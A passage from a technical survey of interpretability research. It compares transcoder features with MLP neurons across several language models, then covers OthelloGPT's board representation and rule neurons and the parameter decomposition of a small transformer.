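| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 24% | 34% |
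| Llama 3.2 1B | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4% | 26% | 14% |

In seven of the 13 models, more than half of the active features in the second half of the model were neuron features. Most neuron features are active far more often than other features, so a small part of the dictionary can supply many of the activations. The share depends on the threshold and the layer. With a threshold of 0.6 at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the share rose from 58% in Gemma 3 1B to 83% in Gemma 3 27B.

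Neuron features are also common among the parts that influence answers. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for eight of the nine transcoders tested this way. In the first third, they made up at most 33%.

A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as the matching neuron, even though the comparison counted only each neuron's stronger activations. In the same layer, a dictionary of 32,000 features matched 78% of the neurons, and one of 256,000 matched 93%. Using a million features did not increase the share further.

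### Whether the other features belong to the model

Two networks can give the same output on an input and still respond differently when the input changes slightly. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore compared the local derivatives of the MLP and the transcoder. The local derivative, or Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate moves a little. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the active features:

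$$J=\sum_{j\ \text{active}} d_j\,e_j^{\top}$$

Here $e_j$ is a feature's input direction and $d_j$ is its output direction. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B studied most closely, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's matrix and the MLP's matrix was about 0.3. Using only the neuron features gave the same similarity, while using only the other features gave about 0.05.

In late layers, the same number of the MLP's own strongest neurons outperformed the full transcoder by 0.1 to 0.2. A value of 0.3 is low, although no sum of a few dozen such terms could match the whole matrix. The test also covers only very small changes to the input, and the researchers did not check whether the other features predict the MLP's response to larger interventions.

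Another test was to train the same transcoder twice from different random starting weights. If a feature reflects something in the model, it should appear in both runs. A feature counted as recurring if both of its directions had a similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run.

| Size of dictionary | Neuron features | Recurring features | Recurring neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
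| 32,000 | 8,100 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 22,000 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred. Of the other features, about 9% recurred in the smallest dictionary and 1% in the largest. Even with a million features, only 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 units that the layer's neurons provide when each sign is counted separately. Sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output showed a similar gap, with 83% of their neuron features recurring, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

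These numbers come from TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features on each token. JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own threshold, gave a different result. A JumpReLU dictionary of 262,000 features had about 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 recurring ones, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. This exception weakens their conclusion that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, and it matters because most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU. But recurrence does not prove that a feature belongs to the model. In Olah's toy example, a frequent input produced a spurious feature, and the same training data could produce the same spurious feature in every run.

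The instability may arise because training leaves many features close to their random starting directions. In a TopK transcoder, features that matched a neuron ended up unrelated to their starting directions, while the other features kept a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most active features had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

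The researchers then started the features' input directions at those of neurons. After training, 92% of the features still had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. Many different sets of directions can therefore imitate the MLP about equally well. This is a reason to distrust features that keep a random direction, but it also means the 92% figure is not evidence that neurons are the right units.

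An MLP can reproduce most of another's output while sharing few of its neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new MLPs of the same design to copy one MLP block of Gemma 3 4B. A copy of the same width had matches for 73% of the original neurons. A copy with an eighth of the width had matches for less than 1%, yet reproduced about 85% of the variation in the block's output. A copy with a quarter of the width had no match for a neuron that fires on opening brackets, but several neurons for dashes, commas and digits together approximated its effect.

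Dictionaries have two other well-known faults, which Arora and colleagues give as reasons to prefer neurons. One is feature splitting, as when some of Haiku's character-count features split into separate features for different line widths. The other is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs that the broad one should cover. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature already carries that information. Training encourages both faults because it rewards having fewer active features.

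Absorption could distort a study of arithmetic. For example, a dictionary feature might respond to results from 150 to 180 except 158, leading a researcher to record an odd rule that the model does not follow. Neurons cannot split or merge in this way, because the trained model fixes their number and weights. Researchers also divide the weights into parameter components partly to avoid splitting. Shabalin and Piotrowski report neither fault in their own transcoders under ordinary training, though they show a public transcoder that splits one neuron's activations between two features.

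### Addition and line breaks in both units

Feucht and colleagues had already traced much of Llama-3.1-8B's addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, so Shabalin and Piotrowski could check how a transcoder represents a known mechanism. From each of three transcoders for that layer, they selected features by the share of the feature's output direction that lies in the answer subspace, the same rule that had identified the neurons. This gave 48, 50 and 87 features. Most were neuron features, and they had the same periods as the neurons.

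The researchers then removed the contributions of the 87 features from the real MLP's output. Of these features, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 matched them less well.

| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The 24 weaker matches | No noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 weaker matches as artefacts of incomplete training, since removing them alone does no harm and only ten of them are active on sums. But removing them along with the other 63 causes a further drop of 45 percentage points, probably because the transcoder spreads the neurons' output over both close copies and weaker matches, and the weaker matches partly compensate when only the close copies are removed. This would also explain why the researchers could predict the weaker matches'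 activations only by using all 28 neurons together.

The narrow rules still appear when the unit is this kind of dictionary feature. Plotted against the two operands, the activations of features that closely matched neurons had patterns much like those of the neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78. The features also have the same wave periods as the neurons. But the description is no shorter, because it needs 48 to 87 features, compared with 28 neurons.

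To study line breaks, they looked in Gemma 3 4B for features like those Gurnee and colleagues had found in Haiku, which respond to a range of positions in a line. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and plotted each unit's average activity against position. In layer 20, seven of the eight clearest features each followed the curve of a single neuron. Most of the seven also matched that neuron's weights, but one matched only its curve.

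The figure of seven in eight covers only the cleanest features in one layer. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for a peak at some position, and 27 of them (19%) were neuron features. Features with only a broad bump also passed this test. Gemma's curve of positions forms in about layer 18, much later than in Haiku, and the neuron features for position start to appear at the same depth.

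If many transcoder features are copies of neurons, they would encode the same heuristics, so finding those heuristics in both units is weaker independent evidence than it seems. This may not apply to Haiku, whose cross-layer transcoder lets features write to later layers. In two public transcoders of that type, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled a neuron. So nobody knows whether Haiku has a neuron that corresponds to its lookup feature for 6 + 9.

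### Where dictionary features do better

Transcoder features are clearly better than neurons at detecting common pairs of words. For each of 1,500 pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers that best detected it. They then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the pairs with transcoder features and for none with neurons.

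Neurons did carry the information, since a classifier using eight neurons per pair detected the pairs almost perfectly. But no single neuron stood for a pair, so a concept that is obvious from one dictionary feature would be hard to see in a list of neurons. The advantage of dictionary features depends on how researchers train the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for one type of transcoder and 2.6% for another. The researchers are also unsure whether the model itself represents the pairs as units.

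In the tests on early layers, neuron features are generally less common, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may have more mixed meanings. Their evidence for copied neurons is therefore stronger for the stage at which a model writes out a sum than for the stage at which it first encodes the numbers.

Mixed meanings also limit how much we can learn from a neuron's strongest activations. The researchers gave a language model ten texts for each of two units and asked which unit another text belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the texts came from the whole range of activations.

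One example shows how a dictionary can help. Gemma 3 4B was translating the Russian word for "red", and three neurons in layer 22 were active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colour words, and the third to similar-looking words such as "ted" and "teddy". One of the researchers' transcoders had features that responded strongly only to "red". The output direction of one was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors:

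$$d_{\text{red}} \approx 0.68\,v_1 + 0.38\,v_2 + 0.15\,v_3 + 0.09\,v_4$$

Here $v_1$ belongs to the neuron for "red" and "transparent" and $v_2$ to the one for colours. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for $v_1$ alone. The feature combines a few overlapping cues into one concept, much as arithmetic neurons with overlapping rules single out an answer. However, a public transcoder for the same layer had only copies of the individual neurons in its graph for this prompt.

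Transcoders also reproduce an MLP's output vector more accurately than its strongest neurons do. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders preserve the model's predictions better too. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed both results for unmodified neurons. They then trained a linear correction to the output of the strongest neurons. The corrected neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did, although their output vectors were less accurate. This comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the correction was trained partly to preserve predictions, while transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the output. In attribution graphs of practical size, Google's transcoders for Gemma still accounted for more of the influence on the answer than neurons did, but the TopK transcoders did not.

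Shabalin and Piotrowski list several other limits. Their main results cover base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text. They measured interpretability automatically and did not run a systematic study with people. All 13 transcoders belong to dense models, which use every neuron in a layer on every token. Most leading open models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them on each token.

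Mixture-of-experts models have so many neurons that a dictionary may add little. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of features in a typical dictionary. In Gemma 4 26B, another mixture of experts, the best neurons matched 20.1% of the word pairs, far more than in the dense models. A transcoder that the researchers trained for Qwen represented only 26% of the layer's neurons, and they advise against using transcoders on such models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further support from Tigges and colleagues, who found sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote short descriptions that predict when its neurons are strongly active.

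## Board rules in OthelloGPT

It is hard to tell whether a language model has an algorithm for addition, partly because there are many ways to add. The board game Othello, by contrast, has one short rule for legal moves, and OthelloGPT, a small transformer, follows it almost perfectly. Researchers have found a simple representation of the board inside the model, but the steps that produce and use it look much more like a bag of heuristics.

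In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a line of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed discs then change colour. OthelloGPT has eight layers with 2,048 MLP neurons each. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each game written as a list of squares such as "D3, E3". The lists do not describe the board, colours or rules. Because the moves are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

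### A board in the residual stream

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early evidence that the model tracks the board. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues, who created OthelloGPT, trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, but linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time.

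Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were right more than 99% of the time from the end of layer 4 onwards (counting from 0). The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its direction every turn, but a probe's direction is fixed. As in modular multiplication, the apparent disorder came from the researchers' choice of labels.

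OthelloGPT also uses these directions. When researchers change a square along them, the model predicts the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Singh and colleagues removed the directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and trained new linear probes on what remained. The new probes did no better than chance, so the layer has no second linear representation of the board.

### Neurons for a thousand patterns

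Being able to read the board from the model doesn't explain how the model works out the board from the moves, or how it gets from the board to the legal moves. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied both steps in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. For the second step, they looked for neurons that detect the patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern consists of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs next to it, and one of the player's own discs at the far end. Three lines of seven squares lead away from a corner, and each can begin with one to six of the opponent's discs, so a corner has 18 patterns, and the whole board has 1,036.

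The researchers treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold. They scored it on 60,000 board positions with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the neuron's detections that are correct and $R$ is the share of matching positions that it detects. They found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. When the researchers included neurons that serve several moves and lowered the threshold to 0.9, the figure rose to 90.6%.

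These percentages count patterns and do not measure how much of the model's behaviour the neurons explain. Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it supports by only 1.5% on average, but hardly affected other moves. Several neurons often support the same move, so this figure probably understates their importance. In the last layer, ablating a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that these last-layer neurons suppress legal moves to even out the probabilities.

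"Heuristic" is a poor name for a neuron with a score of 0.99, because it applies the game's rule almost without error. It is narrow only in that it works for one square, and one sentence about enclosing discs is enough to generate the whole list of patterns. A commenter on the post made a similar point about ordinary programs. If an engineer rewrites a loop that checks for legal moves so that all the checks run at once, the result looks like a mass of unrelated local tests. The commenter suggested using a standard from the theory of circuits, which counts a parallel circuit as an algorithm if a short program can generate it.

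Other neurons follow rougher rules. Some are active at a certain stage of the game, regardless of which moves were played. This can help predict legal moves because corners, for example, are never legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal near the end.

### One rule in one game

Part of the first step, working out the board, uses the same mechanism for every square. According to a companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the first layer appears to have exactly one neuron for each playable square, which is active when a player has just moved there. Attention heads carry the same information forward to later positions. One head attends to the position one move back, another to the position two moves back, and others to all earlier moves by one of the players.

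Ownership is harder to track because discs change colour. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows a single rule through a test game. The sixth move was A4, on the top edge (letters stand for rows and digits for columns). After this move, the disc on C4 belonged to the player who had just moved, so it was "theirs" for the player about to move. After layer 0, the probe gave "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability. After layer 1, it correctly gave "theirs" the higher probability.

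Neuron 421 in layer 1 contributed about 37% of this change. Its output vector pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" at once. About 60% of its activation came from the token for A4 and the neuron in layer 0 that detects A4. The simple rule "if A4 was just played, the discs below it are theirs" therefore explains 60% of 37%, or about 22%, of the change. The two neurons with the next largest effects also push several squares below A4 towards "theirs".

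The rule can fail, because a move to A4 may enclose discs along the top row or a diagonal instead. In 13 of 50 test games, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "theirs" after A4:

- In six games, one of the two squares was empty, and neuron 421 stayed off. When B4 is empty, another neuron in layer 0 suppresses it. If B4 has already been in play, three attention heads switch that other neuron off.
- In seven games, both squares had discs but at least one was "mine". Neuron 421 was active anyway and pushed the board the wrong way. Later layers corrected the mistake, in some games only by layer 4.

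The full rule is therefore "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 are theirs". This is a real heuristic because it is often right, sometimes wrong, and tied to one part of the board. Lin and colleagues report that it does not carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere. They conjecture that the model computes the board state by combining many such rules, but they do not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

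The architecture may make an exact procedure difficult. A person would update the board after every move, which can take 60 steps, but OthelloGPT has only eight layers. As commenters on the post pointed out, it also can't reuse the finished board from the previous move. A layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier positions, and the board there isn't finished until a later layer. The model has to work from unfinished boards, and one way to do so is to apply rough rules and correct the results in later layers.

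Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found a mechanism that seems to use these unfinished boards. Attention heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves and give more weight to recent moves and to discs that have just changed colour. A simplified version of this mechanism was 82% accurate at predicting the colours that the attention blocks wrote. Maar calls this version a rough approximation, but it describes many squares with a single rule.

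### Replacing neurons with their rules

Maar also tested whether neurons flip discs according to simple rules. Each rule specified the disc at the far end of a line, the line's direction and the number of discs to flip. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the others to their average activations. The remaining neurons predicted the layer's changes no better than ablating every neuron, except in late layers, where the method kept many neurons. Maar regards this as mild evidence against interpretable rule neurons, but the test covered only one family of rules, and Maar warns that the code may contain a bug.

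Singh and colleagues tried a more flexible kind of rule. For every neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs that have just flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained at least 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then replaced the activations of well-predicted neurons with the trees' predictions, layer by layer. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages reduced accuracy sharply. This shows that the rules capture most of what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves. However, the other neurons, including more than half of those in layer 5, kept their real activations. Nikankin and colleagues did not run this stricter test on the arithmetic labels in Llama.

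In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues tested whether the rules are specific. A square can be a legal move because of a diagonal or because of a row or column. They ablated the neurons whose trees matched one of these patterns, and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where the other one did. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move lost at least 90% of its probability in 34% of the matching positions and 8% of the others. The neurons do serve particular patterns, but the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the matching positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute, and they acknowledge that single neurons may not be the natural unit.

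### The heuristics hypothesis

The 2024 blog post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* extends this picture to neural networks in general and cites OthelloGPT as evidence. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network has learned, such as a lookup or an AND of two conditions. The post proposes that researchers make heuristics their unit of study and care about features only as the inputs and outputs of heuristics. An explanation of a single run might contain between a thousand and a million heuristics. On this view, a network could still plan or represent a world, but by combining heuristics.

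The post concedes that some versions of this hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because any computation can be split into simple steps if enough steps are allowed. Researchers also find simple rules more easily than complicated structures, which biases the evidence. The post's more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the resulting explanations.

A commenter objected that this claim does not follow from the hypothesis, because a computer made of logic gates is not easy to understand even though the gates are. The commenter suggested adding limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others, so that the hypothesis makes predictions. The post's author preferred to gather more evidence first, and expected automated tools to make large collections of heuristics readable.

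The A4 rule illustrates the objection. We can state it in full and trace its inputs, but we can't predict from it alone whether the model will end up with the right colour for C4, because that depends on many other rules, some of which correct this one.

### Whether the model has one coherent board

If OthelloGPT computes the board with many local rules, its representation of the board might be less coherent than the probes suggest. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. But a probe shows only that the information is available. Llama, for example, represents the months in a circle but does not use that circle for adding.

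*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether models rely on the board when they learn something new. The study fine-tuned Othello models on small sets of randomly generated outputs and examined how the models extended them to other games. The models had produced legal moves nearly 100% of the time, but their generalisations did not follow the board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) notes that the model's representation of the board is especially fragile where different positions allow the same next moves, and attributes this to training, which directly rewards only the distinctions that matter for the next move.

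The training games matter too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. That version could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Cao and colleagues found that even this version gives illegal moves a total probability of up to 7% late in the game, although its most likely move is almost always legal.

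Other results favour a shared board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost two enclosed discs change colour. The same moves can lead to different boards in the two games. Probes for one game could edit the model's board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes.

Where the two games conflict, a circuit of two MLP blocks and one attention head selects the rules. Before a game had revealed which rules applied, 48% of the model's probability on moves legal in only one game went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering it in the other lowered it to 1%. The circuit provides an orderly account in units larger than neurons, but it explains only how the model chooses between the two sets of rules, not how it applies them.

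### A shorter description of the board, but not of the rules

The linear probes are themselves a long list, with 192 separate directions for 64 squares in three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found a shorter description. They gave each square $s$ a vector $r_s$ and each state $c$ a vector $f_c$, and computed a score for every combination:

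$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

The matrix $B$ is a linear function of the model's current activations. This probe used 52 numbers per square and two per state. It was 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 parameters for the separate directions. An ordinary low-rank compression of the same size was 85% accurate.

The vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board, well above the share in two control experiments. Using this probe to edit the model's representation of the board changed the predicted moves as expected. But Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT uses this factorisation, and they did not study how the model computes the board state.

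Sparse autoencoders have not produced a shorter list of rules either. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report that recovered only 9 of 180 board features from OthelloGPT. *I trained OthelloGPT-small, a 600k param model that predicts legal next moves* cites a more favourable earlier finding that autoencoders applied to the outputs of OthelloGPT's blocks rediscovered all the features that probes had found. These features describe the state of the board but not the rules that update it. Cao and colleagues also used autoencoders to detect illegal moves from how far the model's activations shift between moves, but this does not explain how the model applies the rules. Their detector ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time in the residual stream and 75% with the best of eight autoencoders.

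So far, no change of unit has replaced OthelloGPT's many neuron rules with fewer. The shortest description of the pattern neurons is still the rule of the game, and it is unclear whether the model's weights share any of that regularity. One test would be to shift a neuron's pattern by one square and check whether the square vectors of Lee and colleagues predict the weights of the neuron that detects the shifted pattern. If they did, one formula would give the weights of many neurons, as in the modular addition networks. The A4 rule makes this less likely for the early layers, because it has no counterpart elsewhere on the board.

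## Dividing the weights of a small language model

The rules in OthelloGPT would have a shorter description if one formula generated the weights of many neurons. Parameter decomposition is a method for finding such regularities in the weights. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, as neurons do, but training determines the direction each piece reads and the one it writes. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published such a division for every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model.

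### How training chooses the pieces

The method starts from random pieces and trains them while the model stays fixed. For a matrix $W$, the remainder $\Delta$ is the difference between $W$ and the sum of its pieces $U_c V_c^{\top}$, and training keeps this remainder small.

A second network reads the model's activations in all layers and gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the whole piece there. An importance of 0 means that removing the piece, wholly or in part, should not change the output. To check this, the method picks a number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each piece and for the remainder, and runs the model with the weights

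$$W' = \sum_c \big[g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c\big]\,U_c V_c^{\top} + r_\Delta\,\Delta$$

A piece with importance 1 keeps its full strength whatever $r_c$ is, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training minimises a weighted sum of five penalties:

- the difference between the outputs with $W'$ and with $W$ when the values of $r$ are random
- the same difference when an adversary adjusts the values of $r$, step by step, to do as much damage as possible
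- the total importance of all pieces, so that few count as necessary
- an extra charge for pieces that are necessary often, which grows slightly faster than their frequency
- the size of $\Delta$

The first two penalties prevent a decomposition from splitting a single mechanism into what look like separate heuristics. Suppose the days of the week form a circle in a plane, and a matrix rotates that plane so that each day moves three places on. Two pieces with perpendicular input directions can reproduce the rotation, and nearly every day needs both. A decomposition could instead use seven pieces, each of which reads the direction of one day and writes the direction of the day three places later. Each day would then need only one piece, and the rotation would look like seven separate rules. But if the adversary switches on the other six pieces when the input is Tuesday, and removes $\Delta$,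 the output becomes 3.5 times its correct length.

If the model instead stored the days in seven perpendicular directions, seven separate pieces would pass the test, because six of them would receive no input when the day is Tuesday. In principle, the method can therefore distinguish a rotation from a list of rules. Dictionary learning has no such safeguard against producing narrow features that the model doesn't have.

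### From toy networks to a language model

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three faults in the original, attribution-based method. Each component took up as much memory as the whole model. The method also estimated importance from gradients, which are often unreliable, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. The stochastic version introduced the rank-one pieces, the trained importance estimates and the random values of $r$. It recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks.

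The 2026 version added the adversary and the penalty for frequent use. The penalty addresses the problem that a single rank-one piece can serve two unrelated purposes. Some pieces seemed to do one job when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Gated neurons are ambiguous in a similar way.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a transformer with 67 million parameters, four layers and 3,072 neurons per layer. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 pieces at each token position, about eight or nine per matrix. To see how much of the model these pieces capture, they left out $\Delta$ and measured the loss on ordinary text.

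| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it reached the same loss. The necessary pieces on their own therefore predict text about as well as the model did after a tenth of its training. That is a substantial drop in performance, but replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features had also reduced its performance to the level it reached after only 10% of its training. The comparison is rough because the models differ so much.

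The decomposition also fails if the adversary searches for long enough. The damage, measured by KL divergence (which is zero when two sets of predictions agree), was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. So the model depends on some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because an adversary can add up tiny interference from inactive parts of the network until it changes the output. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

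### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP blocks at once. For a given number of active parts, the parameter pieces increased the loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting parts. However, the pieces had been trained to preserve the model's final output, and the transcoders to imitate each block. When the transcoders were trained on the final output too, the pieces no longer did better in every comparison, although the transcoders did well mainly under the exact conditions they were trained under.

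The pieces were about as interpretable as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They measured interpretability by showing a language model several texts on which a piece or feature was active and one on which it was not, and asking the model to find the odd one out.

To test for splitting, the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available, and the number in use hardly changed. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active features grew with the size of the dictionary, and a further check showed that features were splitting.

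The number of pieces is stable, but the pieces themselves can vary between runs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that when the model was decomposed again from different random starts, the best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 in both their input and output directions. Some of this variation is harmless, since any two perpendicular directions in a plane can describe the same rotation. But individual pieces are still less reproducible than the neuron features in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders.

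### One behaviour in several attention heads

In attention blocks, the natural unit is the head, but a piece often spans several heads. One head in the model's second layer attends mostly to the previous token, so a researcher would usually call it a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single pair of pieces produces this attention in several heads at once, so a study of single heads would have divided one behaviour among them. One piece is in the query matrix and the other in the key matrix, which together determine how much each position attends to earlier ones. The model needs the query piece on 97% of tokens and the key piece on nearly 100%. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the query matrix had little effect on average.

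Another pair of pieces follows a much cruder rule. One responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", the other to the word "it", and together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it". This helps to detect phrases such as "it is likely", but the pair also connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A third piece, which responds to "there", "here" and "it", partly duplicates their function. We would expect heuristics to overlap and sometimes misfire, as these rules do, and here they appear in units selected by a search through the weights.

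### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of pieces that preserves this prediction. Six pieces were enough when the only requirement was that the set work with everything else removed. Two of the six respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely, and the other four carry the information that the subject is female. On their own, the six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the whole model's 0.586.

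Yet when an adversary could restore the other pieces in any combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A more robust set had 150 pieces, but the adversary still reduced the probability to 0.443. The six pieces can produce "her", but they can't counteract the parts of the model that favour other words.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, which usually ablates everything outside a circuit in one fixed way. The faithfulness scores for Llama's arithmetic neurons come from such a test, with all the other neurons set to their averages. The scores don't measure what would happen if those other neurons kept part of their activity. But nothing in ordinary use switches parts of a model on and off to cause the most damage, so a circuit that fails only when this is done may still describe the main way the model reaches an answer.

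The researchers repeated the search for "The prince lost his crown". Six pieces were again enough for the prediction, but the ones that carried gender responded to both men and women, though more often to men. When they ran the princess sentence with only these six pieces, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

Many overlapping pieces also help the model to close brackets. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces from the MLP output matrices lowers this to 0.046, and the model predicts other closing marks, such as ")", instead. Earlier pieces carry information about the open bracket. Some respond specifically to angle brackets, some to opening brackets in general, and some to a wide range of punctuation. Llama's arithmetic neurons narrow down an answer in a similar way.

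Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in one MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. To test one of these pieces further, they changed its output direction so that it promoted the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the edit. With only ten examples, fine-tuning disturbed text around emoticons less than the edit did, but other text more. The researchers acknowledge that they chose emoticons because the pieces for them were unusually specific.

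### Whether the pieces are neurons

A piece of an MLP output matrix would match a single neuron if its input direction had only one nonzero coordinate. The search could return such pieces, because the researchers allowed 3,584 for each output matrix, more than the layer has neurons. However, Bushnaq and colleagues describe each output piece as reading a combination of many neurons, which suggests that most pieces don't match single neurons. A combination can still give one neuron most of the weight. Comparing the directions by cosine similarity, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did for transcoders, would show how often this happens.

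The small modular addition networks show how a piece could cut across neurons while a rule for each neuron remained correct. A neuron with frequency $\omega$ and phase $\varphi$ responds to the number $a$ through

$$\cos(\omega a+\varphi)=\cos\varphi\,\cos\omega a-\sin\varphi\,\sin\omega a$$

A hundred neurons with different phases therefore read only two directions in total, the cosine and the sine, so two pieces of the input matrix could describe what all of them read. Each neuron would still fire for its own range of answers.

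The two pieces would not explain the addition, though, because pieces describe the linear steps, while combining two numbers depends on the neurons' nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues trace how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them. As a first step, they estimated how often two pieces of an MLP input matrix act strongly on the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, most pairs hardly interacted. The exceptions were mainly pairs from the same mechanism and pairs involving one of the few pieces that interact with almost all others. They call this measure crude and leave open whether the interactions are simple enough to understand.

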